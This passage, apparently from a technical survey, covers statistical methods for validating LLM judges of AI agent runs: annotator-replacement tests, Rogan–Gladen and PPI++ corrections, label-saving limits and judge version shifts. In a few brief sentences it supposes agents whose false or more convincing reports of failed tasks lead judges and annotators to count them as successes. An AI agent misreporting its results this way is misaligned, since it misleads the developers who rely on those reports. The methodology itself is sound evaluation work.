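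The model can "beat" an annotator who did better than it did, as in this example, so the result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, with smaller values when annotators often disagree. They tested different margins for four models on their ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

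The larger margin for experts reflects the money saved by replacing them. But mistakes on tasks that need experts often have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to take these consequences into account. Developers should choose the margin before they see the results.

The basic test is also too easy when one label dominates. If 95 of 100 runs succeeded and three annotators label all 100 correctly, a judge that passes every run ties with each annotator on the successes and does worse on the five failures. The difference in scores is 0.05, which is within a margin of 0.15, so the test counts the judge as beating all three annotators even though it detects no failures.

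People who rated a set of summaries for consistency gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also favoured the top score passed the test, even though its correlation with people across all the ratings was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and developers should use it for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

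Weak annotators can also make the test easier to pass. GPT-4o passed on a word-association task although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. It failed on MT-Bench's chat comparisons, where it matched the majority 68% of the time, even with a larger margin. The word task had 16 possible answers, and its crowd workers agreed with one another only a third of the time. GPT-4o may well have been a fair substitute for one more crowd worker, but that doesn't make its labels accurate. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately compare a model with weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well their annotators agreed.

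None of the ten datasets contains agent runs. Several of the agent studies described earlier also had only two annotators, so the test has no group consensus to compare against.

### A test without a shared panel

Agent runs take a long time to review, so a study may have to divide them among many people. The alternative annotator test is then hard to apply, because no fixed panel labels every run. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a fixed panel in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their test requires at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gives them.

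The test draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than the margin:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

Here $R_h$ is the alpha among the human labels. If $R_h$ is 0.60, replacing a label may lower alpha to 0.56 but no further. If $R_h$ is 0.90, the limit is 0.89. The value 0.1 came from simulations, in which few models that were worse than people passed.

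Because alpha corrects for chance, the test is much better at catching the judge that passes every run. On the 100 runs with five failures, replacing one correct label per run with "pass" lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48. The annotators agreed perfectly, so the margin is zero and the judge fails the test.

With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items, 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on photographs with known labels. People labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

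The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which contained agent runs. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. The task mattered more than the model, as every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set about persuasion. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passes on one task will be an adequate judge of another.

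Low human agreement is still a problem because the margin grows as people disagree more. A model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This threshold excludes random judges, but labels with an alpha of 0.2 are still a weak guide to whether a particular run succeeded.

Omar and colleagues also state that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. If they all accept the same false report from an agent, replacing one annotator's label with the judge's changes nothing, and the judge passes. In simulations where judges and annotators tended to make the same mistakes, the test still rejected nearly all judges that were less accurate than the annotators. This shows that the test can compare their accuracy, but doesn't show that it can detect when both are wrong.

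### Which errors the use can tolerate

Wang and colleagues measured how judges affect the decisions that depend on them. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. Testing four smartphone agents on six benchmarks gave 24 success rates, and they compared each judge's ranking of these rates with the ranking from human labels.

Judges with higher accuracy produced a better ranking (correlation 0.89), and the correlations for F1 (0.90) and balanced accuracy (0.87) were similar. For precision, the correlation was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30).

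A judge can achieve high precision by passing very few runs. Suppose a judge passes 25% of successful runs and 1% of failed ones. If half the runs succeed, its precision is 96%. But its Youden's J is only 0.24, so a real gap of ten percentage points between two agents' success rates shrinks to 2.4 points in the judge's results, which random variation can easily hide.

The 24 success rates come from different agents on different benchmarks, so part of the correct order reflects which benchmarks are harder. Ranking a few similar agents on one benchmark would be a more demanding test. Wang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy and their rankings on the same runs. But when they picked the judge that did best on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, its accuracy was on average only 2.2 points below that of the best judge for the sixth.

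The researchers also used judges to train an agent. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small model that operates a phone, on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, using four different sources of reward and keeping everything else the same. The success rates below are for the best saved version of each agent, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
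|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in state check | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate evaluators trained better agents. However, the comparison favors the state check, because it was used both to train one of the agents and to score them all. The differences among the three judges are smaller, and three are too few to establish a general rule.

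GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 passed about 3% of failed runs and Qwen about 14%, while GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected many more successful runs. The best version of the agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the best version trained with Qwen, which suggests that false positives do more damage than false negatives. But the final versions tied on the full set of tasks, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

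Lù and colleagues argue that precision matters most when developers filter runs for training, since rejecting a successful run only loses data. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding about rankings. A strict judge can select a clean set of training examples and still be bad at comparing agents, because the good runs it rejects affect the comparison but don't make the training set less clean.

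Lù and colleagues extend their argument to judges that supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but training with the GPT-5-mini judge produced a better agent than training with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5-mini had lower precision. This is probably because rejected runs also affect this kind of training. Wang and colleagues had the agent attempt a task several times, then used training to make the better-scored attempts more likely and the others less likely. If the judge wrongly rejects a success, this method can discourage good behaviour. Neither study settles the matter, since Lù and colleagues trained no agents and Wang and colleagues didn't test filtering.

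For filtering, a developer can convert the precision that training requires into a limit on false positives. If the agent succeeds on a share $x$ of runs and the judge has sensitivity $s$, a precision of at least $P$ requires

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{s \, x \, (1 - P)}{P \, (1 - x)}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 can pass at most 9.8% of failed runs and still reach 95% precision if the agent succeeds 70% of the time. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the limit is 1.8%.

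Developers can also adjust how strict an evaluator is by combining verdicts. Wang and colleagues ran all six judging methods with GPT-5-mini. Requiring three of the six to pass a run gave a precision of 90.0% and a sensitivity of 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered sensitivity to 67.4%, which implies that J fell from about 0.82 to 0.64 on their runs. Five votes would therefore be the better rule for filtering, and three for comparing agents.

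A decision to release an agent may depend mainly on rare, serious failures, which have little effect on overall measures. The developer then needs a separate pass mark for how well the evaluator catches those failures, and enough examples to test whether it meets that mark. In Im's study, the state check caught all 11 forbidden changes to customers' data, but with so few cases, it could miss as many as 24% of such changes. To be 95% confident that an evaluator misses fewer than 5% of such failures, a developer would need to test it on about 59 examples and find no misses.

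## Estimating an agent's success rate with an imperfect evaluator

An evaluator can be accurate enough for its purpose and still misestimate how often an agent succeeds. Developers can correct the estimate if they know roughly how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake. But the correction adds uncertainty, and the corrected estimate can be less reliable than one based on the human labels alone.

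### Why the raw pass rate is wrong

The runs that a judge passes include successes that it recognized and failures that it wrongly accepted. With $x$ for the agent's true success rate, $s$ for the judge's sensitivity and $c$ for its specificity, the earlier formula for the reported rate is

$$y = s\,x + (1-c)(1-x)$$

The judge in the earlier 200-run example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If an agent succeeds in 30% of 1,000 runs, this judge passes 48% of the runs, because it wrongly passes 210 failures and wrongly rejects only 30 successes. If the agent succeeds in 75% of the runs, the judge makes 75 errors of each kind, which cancel out, so the estimated success rate is correct. If the agent succeeds in 95% of the runs, the judge passes only 87%.

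The two kinds of mistake cancel when

$$x = \frac{1-c}{(1-c)+(1-s)}$$

which is 75% for this judge. It overstates the success rate of any weaker agent and understates that of any stronger one. A developer who checked only the total on an agent near 75% would conclude, wrongly, that the judge needed no correction.

Running the agent on more tasks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the bias. With 2,000 runs, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate is 48% plus or minus 2 points, while the true rate is 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with these same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For all but a few true success rates, the interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

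### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for $x$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{y + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{y - (1-c)}{J}$$

The estimated success rate is the difference between the raw pass rate and the false positive rate, divided by Youden's $J$. For the weaker agent, this gives (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60, or 30%.

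In practice, developers have to estimate $s$ and $c$ from a calibration set, which contains runs that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues use an interval that allows for chance variation in the raw pass rate and in both error rates. Its approximate variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + \frac{(1-x)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{x^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

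where $n$ is the number of further runs that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set.

Suppose the 200 labelled runs are the calibration set, with 60 successes and 140 failures, and the judge scores 2,000 more runs by the same agent. The three terms in the bracket are 0.000125, 0.000735 and 0.000135. Dividing their sum by $J^2 = 0.36$ gives a variance of 0.00276, so the standard error is 5.3 percentage points and the 95% margin is 10.3 points. The full interval of Lee and colleagues, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 19% to 40%.

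Uncertainty about the specificity contributes about three quarters of that variance. Even with unlimited further runs, the margin would fall only to 9.6 points, because how often the judge passes a failure can be measured only with labels.

When developers can choose which runs go into the calibration set, Lee and colleagues suggest balancing successes and failures according to the judge's error rates. Their rule of thumb assumes a nearly perfect judge. For this weaker judge, it would give about 130 failures and 70 successes, while the best split under the variance formula is about 156 and 44. The choice hardly matters here, because both splits give a margin between 10 and 11 points.

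### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The agent succeeded on 60 of the 200 labeled runs. If the developers chose those runs at random, the labels alone give an estimate of 30% with a margin of 6.4 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same labels plus 2,000 verdicts, but its estimate is only as precise as one from about 76 labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to measure the agent's success rate directly. It then divides any mistake in those error rates by 0.60, which makes the mistake two thirds larger.

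With unlimited verdicts and a large random calibration set, the correction beats the labels alone only if

$$\frac{(1-x)\,c(1-c) + x\,s(1-s)}{J^2} < x(1-x)$$

In the example, the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.21. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, so $J$ must exceed 0.71. Even a judge with 0.90 for both helps only when the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%.

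Lee and colleagues checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chat answers. None met the condition, though Opus came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons. Some agent evaluators probably would too, since VeriCUA's published error rates on phone tasks satisfy the condition, at least when the benchmark's own state check supplies the reference labels.

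Correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by win rate, using people's votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw rates never ranked all six correctly, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates gave the correct order in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in only 46%. When the calibration share rose to 40%, the corrected rates gave the correct order in 75% of splits and the raw rates in 61%. GPT-4.1's errors had little effect on the order, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise.

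The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled runs are not a random sample of the runs that developers want to assess. For example, if developers collected equal numbers of successes and failures to study the judge, the success rate among the labelled runs would be 50%, whatever the agent's true rate. The correction can still use those labels to recover the true rate.

### Combining labels and verdicts with PPI++

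When developers do choose the labelled runs at random, they can combine the direct evidence from the labels with the judge's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by measuring how far the judge's pass rate differs from the true success rate on the labelled runs, then subtracting that difference from its pass rate on the rest. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are poor:

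$$\hat{x} = L + \lambda\,(V_{\text{further}} - V_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $L$ is the share of labelled runs that succeeded, and the two $V$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the further runs and on the labelled runs. Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI.

Suppose the judge passes 48% of the labelled runs but 50% of the further runs. The labelled runs were then probably slightly harder than usual, so 30% is a little too low. PPI raises the estimate by the full 2 points, to 32%. But a judge that makes many mistakes could also produce such a difference by chance, so PPI++ raises it by less. With $m$ labelled runs and $n$ further runs, the best weight is

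$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{x(1-x)\,J}{y(1-y)}$$

or about 0.46 here, which gives 30.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 33.3%, because it divides the 2-point difference by 0.60.

The precision of PPI++ depends on $\rho$, the correlation between verdicts and labels:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}) = \frac{x(1-x)}{m}\left(1 - \frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2\right), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}$$

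For the example judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.30. The table compares the methods when the judge passes 48% of both sets of runs.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Number of labels that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 48% | 2.2 points | None (the estimate is biased) |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | 10.3 points | 76 |
| Ordinary PPI | 30% | 6.7 points | 181 |
| 200 labels alone | 30% | 6.4 points | 200 |
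| PPI++ | 30% | 5.4 points | 276 |

Ordinary PPI is slightly worse than the labels alone, which is the problem the weight was meant to solve. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the three corrections in the table holds generally. With large random samples and pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be, and Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than ordinary PPI unless the judge is perfect. Maximum likelihood, which finds the success rate and error rates that best fit all the data, does as well as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version of maximum likelihood and extends it to judges whose accuracy varies between parts of the data.

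Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, compared with 76 to 96 points with the older Rogan–Gladen correction. But PPI++ did not improve on using the labels alone. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' verdicts added little information because their $J$ was only 0.14 to 0.46.

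PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the labels alone only when the sample is large. With very few labels, the estimated weight is unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, cites evidence that PPI can then do worse than ignoring the judge. The package doesn't report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 labelled cases. Even with 15, the margin of error would be very wide.

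PPI++ also requires the labelled runs and the further runs to come from the same distribution. A team that labels only the runs that customers complained about will underestimate the success rate, no matter how many verdicts it adds.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, 2,000 verdicts were worth 76 extra labels. Another 20,000 would add almost nothing, because there is a limit to what verdicts can contribute. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

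$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is 1.43 for the example judge, so 200 labels can never be worth more than 287.

Their main result is that the multiplier cannot exceed two when the judge's rate of agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. Suppose the example judge assesses an agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks. It agrees with the labels on 89% of runs, so the condition holds. Out of 1,000 runs, it correctly marks 35 of the 50 failures as failed, but also marks 95 successes as failed. Most of the runs it marks as failed are therefore successes, and its verdicts provide little information about the agent's real failure rate. In this case, 200 labels can be worth at most about 236.

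Whether the condition holds for today's judges depends on the agent as much as on the judge. VeriCUA agreed with the official check on 90.5% of phone runs, and its published rates imply that the agents succeeded on fewer than half of them. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply, and the formula above gives a multiplier of up to about 2.8. On scientific software, VeriCUA agreed with the check on 86.4% of runs and the agents succeeded on only 23.7%, so the limit doesn't apply there either. The multiplier is still only about 1.6, because VeriCUA missed two fifths of the successes. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the condition would hold for nearly every evaluator described so far. Savings are therefore likely to shrink as agents approach perfect scores, unless judges also improve.

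Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it can multiply the labels by at most $2/\epsilon$, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could at most quadruple them. The multiplier can be far lower in practice. On multiple-choice questions and chat comparisons, they found that it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below two for models near the frontier.

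They point out that judges could save more on tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Many agent tasks are like this. For example, opening a reservation to read its date is easier than making the booking, and an evaluator that can open the reservation may be right far more often than the agent.

Comparing two agents usually saves fewer labels than measuring one. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, analyses the case where developers label both agents' runs on the same tasks. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is less difference for the judge to detect. If the versions have similar success rates and the judge's error rates are the same for both, then

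$$\text{gain for the comparison} = \text{gain for one agent} \times \frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}$$

where the gain is the multiplier minus one, $r$ is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes on a task, and $r_\varepsilon$ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With $r = 0.6$ and unrelated errors, the example judge's maximum gain falls from 43% to 17%. In Li's data on coding agents, adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, which is worth about nine extra labelled tasks.

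### Using one agent's error rates to correct another's

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new agent. Lee and colleagues offer some support for reusing them. Suppose the 200 labels come from the old agent, which succeeds on 30% of tasks, and a new agent succeeds on 75%. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, it passes 75% of the new agent's runs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right success rate of 75%. PPI++ with the old labels would give only about 42%, because it treats the old runs as typical of the new ones.

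In their simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true success rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but the estimator behind ordinary PPI did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the Rogan–Gladen correction is robust to a change in the mix of successes and failures.

This conclusion assumes that the judge's chance of passing a successful run is the same in both sets of runs, and that its chance of passing a failed run is too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the answers differ in length or style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, accepts their mathematics but questions whether the assumption holds across models.

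Suppose the new agent succeeds on 28% of tasks but writes more convincing reports, so the judge passes 40% of its failures instead of 30%. The judge then passes 54% of its runs, and correcting for the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of 40%. This makes the new agent appear 10 points better than the old one when it is actually 2 points worse. The raw verdicts showed an advantage of 6 points, so the correction made the error larger.

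A shared correction can't put the agents in the right order if the raw verdicts have them in the wrong order. Using the same $s$ and $c$ for agents A and B gives

$$\hat{x}_B - \hat{x}_A = \frac{y_B - y_A}{J}$$

Dividing by a positive $J$ enlarges the raw gap but never changes its direction. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same limitation, because it can reuse one model's labels for another without bias only if its weight is $1/J$, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen correction.

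Fiedler's simulations compared two models whose true success rates differed by 5 points. In one set, the judge's $J$ was always 0.05 higher on the second model. Even this small difference made the shared correction's intervals miss the true gap too often at moderate values of $J$, and more often still as $J$ fell. In the other set, $J$ was 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.6 on the second. At the largest difference, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time.

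Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so the results concern written reasoning, not agent runs. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions was used for calibration.

On biology questions, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3 than at assessing Qwen. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows each method's estimate of that gap in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

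| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large and 1.6 with Gemma 4 31B. With Mistral Large, it put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but gave intervals too wide to be useful.

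PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, half from each model, and correctly favoured the better model. Its estimates of the gap were still about three times too large, and the interval for Mistral Large missed the true gap. Fiedler links this to the poor quality of the judges. Chance may also have contributed. With such a low $J$ on Gemma 3, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight of less than about 0.1, so its estimate is close to Gemma 3's accuracy on the labelled questions. If the gap between the models was by chance larger on those questions than on the rest, the estimates from both judges would be too high.

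On mathematics questions, the judges' $J$ values were more alike for the two models, and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero. A difference in $J$ that is too small to detect can therefore make one of two nearly equal models appear clearly better.

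The evidence on agents comes from Li, whose main test used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on the same simple program for running coding agents. The test compared 20 pairs of successive versions on 250 problems. Three judges read the patches, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference labels. Each judge's error rate varied between agents, even after Li controlled for the task and for whether the patch had passed its tests. The same was true of four judges of customer-service agents on tau-bench. One of those four reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalized a habit that the benchmark's reward ignores.

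When Li corrected the new version's results with error rates measured on the old version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The size of the increase is uncertain because about a quarter of the resampled ratios between the two errors were undefined. The error rises because, if changes in the judge's error rates shift the new version's pass rate by $\delta$, the correction turns that shift into an error of $\delta/J$. For two versions of similar quality, $\delta$ can easily exceed the real difference between them.

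The judges also passed more failed patches from more capable agents, and their $J$ was lower for those agents. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, on the same problems. Better agents may write failed patches that look more plausible. Or the tests may have been too strict, and the judges were right to pass some of those patches. People have not yet reviewed the patches to settle this.

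Even a judge that treats all agents alike on each task can have different overall error rates for two agents. If the new agent solves harder problems whose solutions are more difficult to recognize, the judge's average sensitivity will fall. Lee and colleagues' result covers changes in how many runs succeed, but not changes in which tasks they succeed on. The evidence from Fiedler and Li favours labelling some of a new version's own runs before making a decision about it, preferably on the same randomly chosen tasks as the old version's.

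### Reporting a corrected success rate

Readers can't judge a corrected success rate without knowing how the developers obtained it. Fiedler recommends stating whether the figure is raw or corrected, which estimator produced it, how many labels it used and which model's output they came from. A report should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$, each with an interval. For the worked example, it could say:

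- **Estimate:** 30% success, with a 95% interval of 25% to 35%, using PPI++.
- **Calibration:** 200 labelled runs, chosen at random from this agent's runs, plus the judge's verdicts on 2,000 others.
- **Judge:** sensitivity 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95), specificity 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) and $J$ 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71).

A comparison of two agents needs these figures for each agent, and the difference in $J$ with its interval. If that interval excludes zero, developers shouldn't use the evaluator's error rates on one agent to correct the other's success rate. Sharing error rates may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero, as the mathematics questions showed. When both agents attempted the same tasks, the interval for the gap between them should account for the pairing, for example by resampling whole tasks and keeping both agents' results for each task together.

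A report should state which sources of uncertainty each interval covers. These may include the choice of labelled runs, the choice of further runs, and changes in the judge's verdict when it scores a run again. All the methods in this section treat the human labels as correct. If annotators passed the Saturday booking because they believed the agent's message, the correction would count it as a success without widening the interval. A report should therefore include who labelled the runs, what they could see and how often they agreed.

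## Replacing one evaluator with another

Developers often have to replace an evaluator while they still rely on its earlier results. The provider may retire the underlying model. The evaluator may fail a new check, such as a test on a transcript edited to change only the booking date. Agents may start producing work it can't assess, such as videos when the evaluator accepts only text. Or a cheaper model that seems just as good may become available, although the savings have to cover the cost of validating it.

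Replacing an evaluator can change an agent's score even when the agent hasn't changed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge and kept its instructions the same. The published error rates imply that the judge's pass rate on the same 140 runs fell from about 63% to 37%, a drop that could be mistaken for the agent getting much worse.

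Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A different score could mean that the new judge is more accurate, that it has different biases, or that it does badly on one kind of item. The surrounding software can also change the score. In one of their experiments, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When the smallest judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the opening round and the final verdict. But whenever the software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't count how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from replacing unreadable verdicts with readable ones.

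The simplest way to investigate a change of evaluator is to have both evaluators score the same stored runs. Suppose the old evaluator passes 96 of 200 runs and the new one passes 100. The new evaluator may have passed the same 96 runs and four others, or it may have passed 24 that the old one failed and failed 20 that the old one passed. In the second case, people need to label only the 44 runs where the evaluators disagree to find out which is more accurate, because on every other run both are right or both are wrong.

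### How a judge's scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when developers move to the next version of the same model. (This is Harry Yang, not the Zongyou Yang who led the study described above.) They represent a judge's score for an item $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, $w$ contains the weights of the criteria, $b$ makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and $g$ converts the total to the reporting scale. A new version can change $b$, $w$ or $g$.

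Suppose a judge gives each booking run two marks out of 10, one for the result and one for the clarity of the agent's message. Run A earns 8 for the result and 4 for the message, run B earns 5 and 9, and run C earns 7 and 8. The old judge gives the result 80% of the weight. The table shows its scores and those of three possible replacements.

| Run | Old judge | All scores shift | Order changes | Scores no longer differ |
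|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 7 |
| B | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7 |
| C | 7.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 7 |

If only $b$ changes, every score here rises by 1.5 points. With a pass mark of 7, run B now passes. Developers can undo the increase with a score mapping, a formula that converts one judge's scores to the other's scale. Here, they just subtract 1.5.

If the new judge gives the result only 40% of the weight, run A falls from joint first to last. No score mapping can convert the old scores to the new ones, because runs A and C used to have the same score and now have different ones.

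If $g$ becomes flat, every run gets the same score, say 7. The judge's written reasons may still describe the differences between the runs, but no conversion can recover those differences from the scores.

Judges that give only pass/fail verdicts can change in similar ways. A more lenient judge passes more of both the successful and the failed runs. A judge that weighs the criteria differently changes some passes to fails and some fails to passes. If a judge passes almost every run, its Youden's J is close to zero.

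### Upgrades of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested upgrades of three models with 348 research proposals from *SoundnessBench* (2026). The proposals come from submissions to machine-learning conferences and include human reviewers' ratings. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as anchors, a fixed set that the old and new versions of a model both score so that developers can compare the versions. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 had known flaws, and 24 were ordinary proposals. The models' weights were public, so the researchers could store exact copies and keep everything else the same.

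The table gives the average change and the gap between sound and flawed anchors in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of proposals in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The gap is calculated from the anchors, and the other rows from 220 or 300 other proposals.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
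|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs with the same new score | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement when each version scores twice (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
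| Change in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The change between Qwen versions came closest to a simple shift in scores. Mappings fitted on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed at least about three quarters of the average difference. But a mapping fitted on all 220 removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved, partly because much of that variation was noise. When the researchers scored the proposals a second time, the individual differences between the Qwen versions correlated only weakly (0.25) with those from the first time.

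For Gemma, that correlation was 0.81, so the changes in individual proposals' scores were mostly real. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. These changes largely cancelled out in the average.

The new Gemma also agreed with human ratings of soundness better than the other five judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A replacement can therefore be a better judge even when developers can't convert the old evaluator's scores into its own.

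Anchors need to cover the range of scores that the judge will give in use. The old version of Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they provided little information about the rest of the scale. A mapping fitted on 24 of them increased the average difference on other proposals from about 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

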